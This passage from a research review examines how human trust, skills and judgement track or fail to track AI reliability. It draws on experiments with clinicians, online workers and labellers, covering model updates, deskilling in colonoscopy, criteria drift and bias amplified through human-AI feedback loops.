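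First impressions are harder to reconcile with the rule. With a = 0.05, the starting level accounts for less than 1% of trust after 100 outcomes. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, had 80 online participants judge 300 times whether an image contained more orange or more blue pixels. An automated assistant recommended an answer each time. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% in ten-point steps for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. After each trial, participants saw the correct answer and whether they had been right.

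Holland and Neyedli found no reliable change in trust from block to block. Each level of reliability lasted 50 trials, long enough under the rule for trust to move almost all the way to the new level, so the two groups should have swapped places in trust by the end. But participants who had started with the reliable assistant reported higher trust throughout. Self-confidence did not change either.

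Performance did rise and fall with the assistant's reliability, so participants must have kept following its recommendations to a considerable extent. That may have been reasonable some of the time, because the split between the colours was only 51 to 49 and many people could probably do little better than guess. The experiment did not measure unassisted performance, so it cannot settle this. Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback stabilised trust, but every participant received feedback, so they had no comparison group. They also mention a fall in trust in both groups, which conflicts with their results. The experiment does show that telling people the right answer is not enough to make their reported trust follow reliability.

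### Physicians and a failing heart-sound system

Clinicians rarely learn the right answer within seconds of a decision. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI system getting worse as they worked with it. The 48 participants included 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 people with more experience. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the system's advice, after reading that it had been 96% accurate in validation.

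Schlicker and colleagues edited the advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, then 50%, then none. In the last block they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone badly wrong. The published procedure doesn't mention telling participants the correct diagnosis.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the system alone, so they must have rejected roughly one or two of its nine correct recommendations. In the later blocks they did better than the system but worse than physicians working unassisted. In the last block they must have agreed with the system about 42% of the time, because it was always wrong and there were only two possible answers.

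Participants' stated trust barely changed as the system went from nearly always right to always wrong. Their agreement with "I trust the system" fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale where 3 is neutral, which is poor resolution. After the experiment, only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that reliability had declined. When asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed it becoming less reliable.

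Half the participants classified each recording and rated their confidence before they saw the system's answer, and could then revise their own. This design, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept advice. Schlicker and colleagues expected this group to reject bad advice more often, but it did no better overall. In the last block, it was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for participants who saw the advice first.

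The forced first answers are still useful as an unassisted baseline. Unassisted accuracy did not fall significantly across the blocks, even when sound and picture no longer matched. After participants saw the advice, their accuracy fell below that baseline, so they changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones.

Schlicker and colleagues' explanation is that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the system. In the cognitive-forcing group, confidence before the advice had fallen by the third block, although unassisted accuracy was stable. Trust had fallen detectably only by the fourth. Doubting oneself first could be reasonable. For example, a physician might be right 75% of the time when working alone and believe that the system is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, the system is right and the physician wrong in 0.96 × 0.25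 = 24% of cases, while the physician is right and the system wrong in 0.04 × 0.75 = 3%. The physician should then side with the system in eight out of nine disagreements.

So as long as the physician still believes the 96% figure, each new disagreement looks like the physician's own mistake. More frequent disagreements should eventually weaken that belief. Under the same assumptions, a system that is 90% reliable disagrees with the physician on about 3 recordings in ten, one that is 60% reliable on 4.5, and one that is always wrong on 7.5. The first increase would be easy to miss in a block of ten recordings. The last should be noticeable, but by then the physician may have learned to expect to be wrong.

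The pasteurisation experiments suggest that operators decide whether to override a system by weighing their trust in it against their confidence in themselves. If so, losing trust gives them little more reason to override when their self-confidence falls too. In the heart-sound study, participants' confidence after seeing the advice fell by 0.35 points, almost exactly as much as trust, though the two were measured on different five-point scales.

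The evidence that confidence falls faster than trust is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. The analysis was exploratory and compared when each decline became detectable, not how large it was. Participants rated their confidence after every recording but their trust only after every fifth, and trust ratings varied more between people, so a fall in trust was harder to detect. No group worked with a system that stayed reliable, so tiredness or boredom could also have lowered confidence.

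Other limits make it hard to apply the figures to a hospital. The session was short, the blocks always came in the same order, and the mismatched cues in the last block coincided with the drop to 0%, so Schlicker and colleagues can't separate the effects of the two. A real system would probably fail less completely and perhaps intermittently, which should make the decline harder to notice. On the other hand, participants had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information to contradict the advice, and more than a third had not yet qualified. The finding that cognitive forcing failed comes from one narrow task, and Schlicker and colleagues call for tests in other settings.

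### A classifier that asks for help

If people cannot easily learn a system's error rate, it may help if the system flags answers that are likely to be wrong. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared two image classifiers that were both 80% accurate. One used the probability it assigned to its chosen label as its confidence, which is often a poor guide to whether the label is right. The other had an additional neural network trained to predict whether the classifier would be correct.

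Sixteen engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories worked with both classifiers, on 50 images each. The classifier signaled whether it needed help, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to take over. The participant then saw the classifier's label and confidence and rated overall trust. Trust in the classifier with better self-assessment was about 34% higher in the first round of eight participants and about 52% higher in the second round, which had eight others.

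The two classifiers made equally many mistakes, so participants' trust reflected more than average accuracy. The better self-assessment also led participants to take over needlessly less often in the first round, 4.1 times per session compared with 9.4 for the other classifier. They let through about 2.4 of the ten errors, compared with 4.8, and the team's accuracy was 95% instead of 90%. Participants could see which answers to question, so they did not need to lower their trust in all of them.

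This is also one of the few trust experiments in which the machine adjusted to the person. In the first round, the classifier initially requested help whenever its confidence was below 50%. The threshold fell by five points each time a participant ignored a request and rose by five each time a participant stepped in uninvited. This rule works only if people ignore requests because help is unnecessary. If operators ignore them because they are tired, the system will request help less often just when the operators are also checking less.

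The task favoured good results because participants could recognise a clear picture of a dog at a glance and saw the classifier's answer after every image. A plant operator often can't tell whether advice is good even after studying it. All the participants also had experience with AI. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method guarantees accurate self-assessment, especially in unfamiliar situations.

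### Why average trust is not enough

Operators can rely on a system at a rate that matches its accuracy and still rely on it in the wrong cases. Suppose a system recommends one of two actions and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Two operators each follow its advice 80 times, but the first picks those cases at random, while the second can usually recognise bad advice.

| Out of 100 recommendations | First operator | Second operator |
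|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations followed, out of 80 | 64 | 76 |
| Bad recommendations followed, out of 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Recommendations followed in total | 80 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 92 |

Both operators look perfectly calibrated if one compares how often they follow the adviser with how often it is right. The first still makes 12 more mistakes than the adviser would have made alone. The share of correct decisions is

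r × g + (1 − r) × (1 − b),

where r is the adviser's reliability, g the share of good advice the operator follows and b the share of bad advice followed. The gap between g and b measures discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad. An average trust rating contains no information about that gap.

The operator improves on the adviser only by rejecting more bad recommendations than good ones. This gets harder as the adviser improves. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, an operator who rejects 4% of its good advice must reject more than 76% of its bad advice to do better than the adviser alone.

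*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people adopted a model's suggestion when it was right and when it was wrong. It used questions on which the model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident, ranging from reading comprehension and expert science to spotting deceptive AI behaviour. The participants were experienced online workers but not experts in these subjects, and they saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. Of these workers, 77% adopted the model's suggestion when it was correct and 61% did so when it was wrong.

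People adopted suggestions only 16 percentage points more often when the model was right than when it was wrong. The model was right on 46 of the 122 test questions, or about 38%. If the two adoption rates are applied to these questions, people adopted about 67% of suggestions, and about 43% of the adopted ones came from questions the model had answered correctly, only slightly more than the 38% expected from picking suggestions blindly.

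Seeing the suggestions still raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own. The gain came mainly from questions the model got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions it got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. People were mostly accepting the model's correct answers rather than correcting its mistakes, though overall accuracy alone might suggest otherwise.

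People would not necessarily have done well by rejecting the model more often. On the questions it got wrong, those who rejected its suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time, compared with 22.0% for those who adopted it. Adopters could still be right because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. People need some skill at the task to benefit from rejecting bad advice, because they also have to find a better answer.

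Xu and colleagues also compared the majority's answers with and without assistance. On 15 questions, the majority was right without assistance but wrong after seeing two incorrect suggestions. On another 20, the majority failed to use a correct suggestion they were shown. In some of those cases the correct suggestion was listed second, and people seemed to fix on the first. Any single measure of "too much trust" would miss one of these problems.

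People can agree with a system without being influenced by it. In the heart-sound experiment, a physician who was right 75% of the time and ignored the advice would still agree with it on about 70% of recordings in the first block and 25% in the last. To measure influence, researchers need to know the person's answers before and after the advice, and the correct answer. They can then count how often advice turned a wrong answer into a right one and how often it did the opposite. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two further tests of oversight: whether the person and system together do better than the system alone, and whether they do at least as well as the person alone. In the first block, participants using the system did no better than the system alone, and from the second block on they did worse than a person alone.

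Most research doesn't measure whether trust follows a system's reliability. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust. Of those, 41 used people's own reports, 17 observed behaviour, and only 6 compared trust or reliance with how well the AI performed. Some used more than one method. Strong and colleagues warn that an increase in reported trust is not evidence that people rely on a system appropriately.

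Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated does not show whether it is. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that those who trusted their chosen system more also tended to feel surer that their trust matched its performance. The survey did not measure how the systems performed, so people who trusted a bad system too much could have given the same answers.

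## How skills and interpretations change with use

After a year with the control-room adviser, an operator has a working understanding of how it behaves and where it fails. Researchers call this understanding a mental model, and the operator uses it to decide which recommendations to check. But the operator developed it by using one version of the adviser, and the next version may fail in different places.

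Months of use can also change what people count as a good answer, how they interpret evidence, and how well they could do the job alone. Research on these changes mainly covers how people adapt to models. In the experiments on updates, the model changes too, but on a schedule the researchers set rather than in response to its users.

### Updates that improve the model and harm the team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make the wrong decision for some of them.

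Bansal and colleagues tested this with a web game in which paid online workers inspected objects on an imaginary assembly line. An AI assistant named Marvin recommended whether to call each object defective. Accepting the recommendation earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong. Workers could instead press "compute", which always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted everything would break even. Workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. The true answers were random, so nobody could become an expert at the inspection itself.

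Halfway through the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. In one group, the new version made no errors that the old one had not made, and the update raised workers' earnings. In another, it made errors on objects the old one had got right, and these workers then earned less than workers whose Marvin never improved. They had to relearn where Marvin made mistakes, and until they did, they confidently accepted bad recommendations.

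The damage can be so large because accepting a wrong recommendation loses $0.16, while accepting a correct one earns $0.04. Before the update, a worker who knows exactly where Marvin fails accepts 80 of every 100 recommendations and earns $3.20. If all 15 of the new version's errors fall among the 20 recommendations the worker already rejects, a worker who changes nothing still earns $3.20, and one who learns which five are now correct earns $3.40. If all 15 errors instead fall among the 80 the worker accepts, a worker who changes nothing earns 65 × $0.04 − 15 × $0.16, or $0.20. The update can therefore raise earnings by at most $0.20, but can reduce them by $3.00 until the worker learns where the new errors are.

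Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score:

C = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right.

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors. The harmless update in the example scores 80/80 = 1, and the harmful one scores 65/80, or about 0.81.

The score is less informative for very accurate models. In the doctor's case, the old version gets 95 of 100 patients right and the new one 98. Even if both of the new version's errors fall on patients the old version got right, the score is 93/95, or about 0.98. But suppose both errors fall among 20 elderly patients, all of whom the old version got right. The new version is then wrong on 2 of those 20, an error rate of 10% in the group the doctor had stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues therefore distinguish an update that introduces no new errors from one that introduces none in the cases where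 a particular user trusts the model. Developers with thousands of users can rarely track what each of them trusts, so they have to use the overall score.

The score is also based on the assumption that people either accept advice in full or reject it. An update could make the control-room operators' habit of halving cuts harmful and still score 1, because the new version's advice would contain no new errors.

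Bansal and colleagues also trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and failure to repay loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Every model improved with the extra data, yet the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A score of 0.40 means the new version was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Ordinary updates may well score higher, since few products get 25 times as much training data in one step.

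Standard training pays no attention to which errors are new, so Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for them:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right.

Raising λ makes the new version more compatible but reduces its accuracy, slightly at first and then more as λ increases. Training the new version to imitate the old one's outputs worked less well, partly because it also copied the old version's mistakes. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) connects this trade-off with the design guideline "Update and adapt cautiously", which says that developers should limit disruptive changes.

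Developers could instead tell people what has changed. Bansal and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because frequent updates would mean repeatedly retraining experts, and changes in a model's errors often can't be summarized in a form people can read. Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, and workers saw the result of every decision immediately. Plant operators have neither advantage, so they would probably take longer to notice that their mental model was out of date. But they understand distillation columns, a kind of knowledge the game was designed to exclude, so some bad advice would look wrong to them.

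### When the idea of a good answer changes

Operators also have an idea of what the adviser ought to recommend, and this idea can shift as they judge its output. Researchers first studied this problem in people who label data for machine learning. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) use "concept evolution" to mean changes in a labeller's own idea of the category. Someone sorting pictures into "cat" and "not cat" will eventually have to decide whether lions and cat posters count as cats, and a decision made at the 150th picture may contradict one made at the tenth.

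*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports that nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, an expert's two labels matched for 81.7% of the pages and differed for about 37 pages.

Some of this is ordinary inconsistency. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) found that annotators contradicted their own answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. But random slips should move about as many pages into a category as out of it. For six of the nine experts, significantly more pages moved in one direction than the other, which suggests that these experts had changed what they counted as part of the category.

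Kulesza and colleagues' remedy, structured labelling, lets people sort doubtful items into named groups, such as "lions", and move a whole group once they have decided. People who used it revised their labels more often and labelled more consistently.

People's standards for judging a language model's outputs can change as they read those outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They built a tool that generates automatic checks for a language model's output, has the user grade a sample as good or bad, and keeps the checks that best match the grades. Nine practitioners who used language models at work tried it on a task in which a model picked out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

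The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered many of those criteria only by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output. Five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to pass an output if most of its items were proper nouns. Another was unsure whether the model should be allowed to turn the hashtag "#Nike" into the name "Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

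Some of these changes are improvements, but others may not be. The practitioner who came across the hashtags had found a real gap in the instructions, and filling it made the criteria better. The grades don't show whether the two who relaxed the rule on proper nouns had decided that the strict version was pointless or had lowered their standard to what the model could manage, as the Wekinator students did when they changed their goals to suit the instrument.

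Suppose 60 of 100 outputs contain only proper nouns, 25 contain mostly proper nouns, and 15 contain few. Under the strict rule, 60% pass. Under the relaxed rule, 85% pass, though the model is the same. A manager who compared the two months would conclude that the model had improved a lot. If developers pooled the grades, the 25 outputs with mostly proper nouns would count as bad in one month and good in the next. A gradual change in standards like this could also explain some of the rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues found among code reviewers, alongside the explanations they considered.

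Labels can be consistent and still be wrong. One practitioner in Shankar and colleagues' study twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, solely to match earlier grades. It would have been better to change the earlier grades, as several participants did.

The study is small, and each session lasted about an hour on a task the researchers supplied. It shows that criteria drift happens quickly, but not how far it goes over months or whether people's criteria eventually settle. Some drift would occur without AI, since the experts in the labelling study changed their minds about web pages without seeing any model output. The particular risk with AI is that people form their standard from examples a system produces and then use that standard to judge the same system.

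### How a wrong label distorts the evidence

AI systems should have less influence on how people judge factual outcomes than on their standards of quality. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would correct an AI system's mistake when the results of their own treatments contradicted it. Their two experiments, published in July 2026, involved 223 people recruited online who said they worked as doctors.

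Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered under either label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect.

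At the end, the physicians gave the drug a rating from 0 to 100 for its effectiveness in each kind of patient. Vinas and colleagues treat the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

| Experiment and AI label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, high sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First, low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second, high sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
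| Second, low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' own choices helped make the labels look right. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, simply because more of the first group got the drug. To notice this, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients under each label, but only about three "high sensitivity" patients went untreated.

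In the second experiment, the two groups recovered at the same rate, but a typical physician would still have seen about 16 treated patients recover under one label and about 8 under the other. Both ratings for "high sensitivity" patients are close to 70, which is roughly what people would answer if they ignored the untreated patients, since 70% of treated patients recovered.

Physicians who gave the drug to more "low sensitivity" patients also rated it as more effective for those patients, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.57 in the two experiments. Treating people may have shaped what the physicians believed, but a physician who came to believe in the drug would also prescribe it more.

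After only sixty patients, a physician who started out trusting the labels could reasonably keep believing in a gap of 20 points. For one physician treating at the average rates, the difference in recovery between treated patients under the two labels would have a margin of error of roughly 28 percentage points in the first experiment and more in the second. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the system may be sensible when a doctor knows nothing else about a disease. The ratings of the useless drug are much harder to defend, because treated and untreated patients recovered equally often, and chance could not plausibly hide an effect as large as 68, or even 47.

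The AI labels explain the gap of about 20 points between the two kinds of patient, but not the whole error in those ratings. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the experiments had no group that worked without labels. The experiments also do not show that AI labels are worse than other labels. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, using labels that they did not attribute to AI.

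Physicians' ratings of the system's reliability and their general attitudes to AI did not predict how far they followed the labels in the first experiment. Here too, what people said about a system was a poor guide to their reliance on it. The task left out everything a doctor would normally know, such as the patient's history, and nobody told the participants whether the system had been validated. A clinic offers more ways to notice a bad label, but its feedback is slower and messier than in the experiment, where participants saw a result after every patient.

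### Losing skill and gaining it in colonoscopy

Bainbridge argued that operators lose skills they no longer practise. The best evidence on whether this happens with current AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The standard measure of quality is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can highlight suspicious areas on the screen in real time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which this highlighting raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

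Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared experienced doctors' unassisted colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The detection rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

This kind of comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. The centres were busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations including the AI-assisted ones, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The mix of patients may also have changed in ways the records did not capture. The comparison included no similar centres without AI, so it can't show whether detection was falling anyway. Sánchez classes the result as a signal, meaning a finding that other studies need to test because it comes from a single study or a design open to confounding.

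Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. They were switching between examinations in which AI highlighted polyps and examinations in which it didn't. After several assisted cases, a doctor may search the screen less actively in an unassisted one, waiting for highlights that won't appear. That would be a problem of attention, and it might disappear within weeks if the AI were removed.

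*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% once it was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients and other factors, the final rate was no better or worse than the rate before AI. The six experienced doctors stayed at about the same level, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

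The Norwegian doctors showed neither a loss of skill nor a lasting gain from the AI, but the result does not rule out a loss like the one in Poland. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. AI also made no measurable difference to their detection while they were using it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors had about a year and a half more practice by the last phase than in the first, and learning from that practice could have hidden some loss, although Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

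There is also some evidence that people learn from AI and keep what they learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors trained with AI to three trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 unassisted examinations after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. They also found flat growths called sessile lesions more often (12.5% against 7.1%).

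Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training taught the doctors to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. The AI-trained group did take about a minute longer per inspection, but inspection times were missing for 38% of patients. The larger problem is that each group had only three doctors. The difference in detection looks very precise because there were 6,000 patients, but one gifted or careful trainee could have produced much of it.

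Mitchell and colleagues fear that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the basic skills they would need to oversee it. The help that trainees received in Orzeszko and colleagues' study may be unusually good for learning. A box on the screen marks a polyp, and the trainee sees what it looks like and has to decide what to do about it. An agent that writes a whole program gives a beginner much less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts are also at risk when they work slightly outside their field, for example when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

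None of the three colonoscopy studies tracks doctors' unassisted performance over years of AI use against a comparison group that never adopted the system. A hospital that uses AI for every patient would have no record of how its doctors perform without it, and would learn how much skill they had lost only when the system failed.

### Losing the knowledge that the model lacks

A person can keep all their skills and still contribute less to a team with an AI system, because human input is valuable there mainly when the person knows something the system does not. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) call this unique human knowledge. In their experiments, AI advice made individuals more accurate, but it also made their answers more alike, and people were less often right where the AI was wrong. In simulations based on this data, groups with AI advice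 did far worse than groups without it.

Individuals can become more accurate while the group becomes less accurate. Suppose that people working alone are right 70% of the time, that they make their mistakes independently, and that an AI system is right 80% of the time. If five people answer alone and the majority decides, the group is right about 84% of the time, because the others outvote one or two people who are wrong. If all five follow the AI, each person's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the group's falls from 84% to 80% because everyone now gives the same answer and no one outvotes the AI's mistakes.

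The person's contribution to the system shrinks in the same way. If the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, a person working alone is right in 70%, and their errors are independent, then the person is right and the AI wrong in 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of all cases. In those cases, an override would help and a correction would teach the model something new. A person who always follows the AI makes none of these overrides or corrections, despite being more accurate than before.

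Real people make many of the same mistakes, so taking the majority answer helps less than the calculation suggests. People may have hardly any distinct knowledge to lose on questions they know very little about, such as the hard ones in the study by Xu and colleagues.

Fügener and colleagues' finding concerns the answers people give while looking at advice, so it does not show that people forget what they knew. If they still have the knowledge but leave it out of their answers, asking them to answer before they see the advice would recover it. That may not work for operators who have not formed their own view for years, because they may no longer have the knowledge. The colonoscopy studies come closer to testing for this loss, but they cover months, and they measure how much doctors find, not whether they find what the AI misses.

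### Will people adapt, as they did to search engines?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects on thinking are modest and will shrink as people get used to AI agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. On this view, designers who treat today's findings as permanent are designing for a period that will end.

Some evidence supports this. In Bansal and colleagues' game, workers who received a harmful update recovered once they had learned where the updated AI, Marvin, made errors. When the Norwegian doctors went back to working without AI, they did about as well as before.

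Mitchell and colleagues make three replies. First, they argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. Second, they point to growing numbers of people who report losing concentration or critical ability, and to a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Third, they argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust, and that better reasoning can make some of the agents' errors worse, such as inventing nonexistent tools.

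The second reply is the weakest. People's reports about their own thinking may be wrong, and brain activity during an assisted task shows what people do with help, not what they could do later without it. Neither kind of evidence shows whether the effect would last, which is the point in dispute.

The reply about speed is stronger, though Mitchell and colleagues make it partly about cognitive science failing to keep up with AI, and users may well adapt before researchers have studied them. A better version of the argument draws on Bansal and colleagues' results. Each update can make part of a user's mental model wrong, so keeping up depends on relearning a system's weak spots before the next version arrives. Marvin's users worked with 75 objects and a simple rule, and they saw the result immediately each time. A person supervising an agent may see few of its errors and get a new version within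 weeks.

The difference between judging a document and authorising an action matters most for the feedback people get. Someone who opens a useless search result usually knows within seconds and can try again, and people learn from thousands of such failures what a search engine is good for. An agent's mistake may surface weeks after the user approved the action, or never. Even quick feedback may not be enough. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' second experiment learned the outcome for all 60 patients, and on average they still believed the drug worked, although it had no effect.

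## How judgement and values shift under a model's influence

The physicians who kept believing that a useless drug worked could have corrected that belief from the outcomes they saw. A system can also change how strictly people grade what they see, or how much they care about one goal compared with another, and outcomes are much less useful for judging whether those changes are mistakes.

Suppose the adviser in the control room offers two ways to run the distillation column. On ten-point scales, plan A scores 9 for throughput and 5 for safety margin, while plan B scores 6 and 8. The operators combine the two scores as

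overall score = (1 − w) × throughput + w × margin,

where w is the weight they give to margin. With w = 0.6, they prefer plan B, by 7.2 to 6.6. A year later, the same operators prefer plan A.

They may have changed a belief. If they now think high throughput is less dangerous for the column, they might raise plan A's margin score to 7, and it then wins with 7.8 although they care about safety as much as ever. Or they may have changed their standard of judgement, so that they expect the same danger but give 7 to a margin they would once have given 5, much like the practitioners whose criteria drifted. Or they may have changed a value. If w has fallen to 0.4, plan A wins by 7.4 to 6.8 with every score unchanged.

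The log looks the same in all three cases. New measurements of the column could test the belief, and having the operators regrade old cases could reveal a changed standard. To detect a changed value, someone would have to hold the scores constant and ask the operators to choose again. Nearly all the experiments so far concern judgements that have a right answer, so they provide much more evidence about beliefs than about values.

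### A slight bias passed through a model

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a small error from people to a model and then to new people. Fifty participants each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers. It classified about 65% of 300 new groups as more sad, although again only half of them were.

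The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. Participants were right only 63% of the time, and when a classifier can't predict an answer from the picture, it does best by guessing the more common one. If the answers were random except that 53% were "more sad", always answering "more sad" would match 53% of them, while giving that answer at random 53% of the time would match only 0.53² + 0.47², or 50.2%. Glickman and Sharot trained a classifier on answers like these, and it called every group "more sad". When they instead used correct answers with 3% switched, the bias stayed at 3%. Overrides from busy operators are probably closer to the noisy answers than to the mostly correct ones.

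Fifty new participants then worked with the classifier trained on human answers. They judged each group, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own, which they did in 33% of disagreements. Their first answers matter more, because they gave them before seeing the classifier's answer for that group and so could not have copied it. The share of "more sad" first answers rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, as participants picked up the classifier's bias from earlier groups.

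In a comparison chain, people replaced the classifier. They studied the first participants' answers and then judged new groups, and another 50 participants saw those judgements.

| Share of "more sad" answers | Chain with a classifier | Chain of people only |
|---|---|---|
| First participants | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Classifier, or people in its place | about 65% | 54.8% |
| New participants, alone | 49.9% | 50.6% |
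| New participants, first answers while working with the above | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The small rise in the human chain was not significant. The classifier had a larger effect partly because its bias was stronger and partly because participants believed it was an AI. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the classifier was another person, "more sad" answers reached only 55.3% in the last block. When they presented human answers as an AI's, "more sad" answers reached 54.6%, although the same human answers had caused no detectable rise when labelled as human.

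An accurate system improved people's judgement in the same way. In another task, 120 participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, again before seeing an algorithm's answer. With an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. With one that overestimated by about 25 points, their own estimates rose by about 2 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures the two had influenced them equally.

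For the third task, Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. After seeing these pictures, participants chose a White man as the most likely financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4% beforehand. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

All three tasks measured beliefs about the world, or something close to them, and none measured values. In the face task, participants may have seen the faces as sadder, or they may have changed their standard and needed less sadness to answer "sad". Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the classifier on the new participants' answers, so they did not test whether the bias would keep growing. By their description, participants in the face task never learned the correct answers, and Glickman and Sharot accept that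 learning from a system that seems superior can be perfectly rational.

### Later experiments and evidence from the field

Glickman and Sharot left open whether the bias lasts. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had participants classify 60 images of fictitious tissue with a biased AI system and then 25 without it. Although participants only had to judge whether dark or light cells were more numerous, some of the system's bias carried over into their unassisted answers. Warning them about errors beforehand reduced this, and telling them the system was wrong 20% of the time worked better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. But in the last of the three experiments, even assisted participants who had been warned made more errors than people who had worked alone throughout.

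A bias can therefore persist for at least a few dozen decisions after people stop using the system. Vicente and Matute also describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues, who noticed an unintended change in a group of clinicians' decisions after the clinicians had repeatedly seen a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe that the clinicians had worked out the model's criteria and adopted them. If so, their standard of judgement changed at work, but a single case can't exclude other causes.

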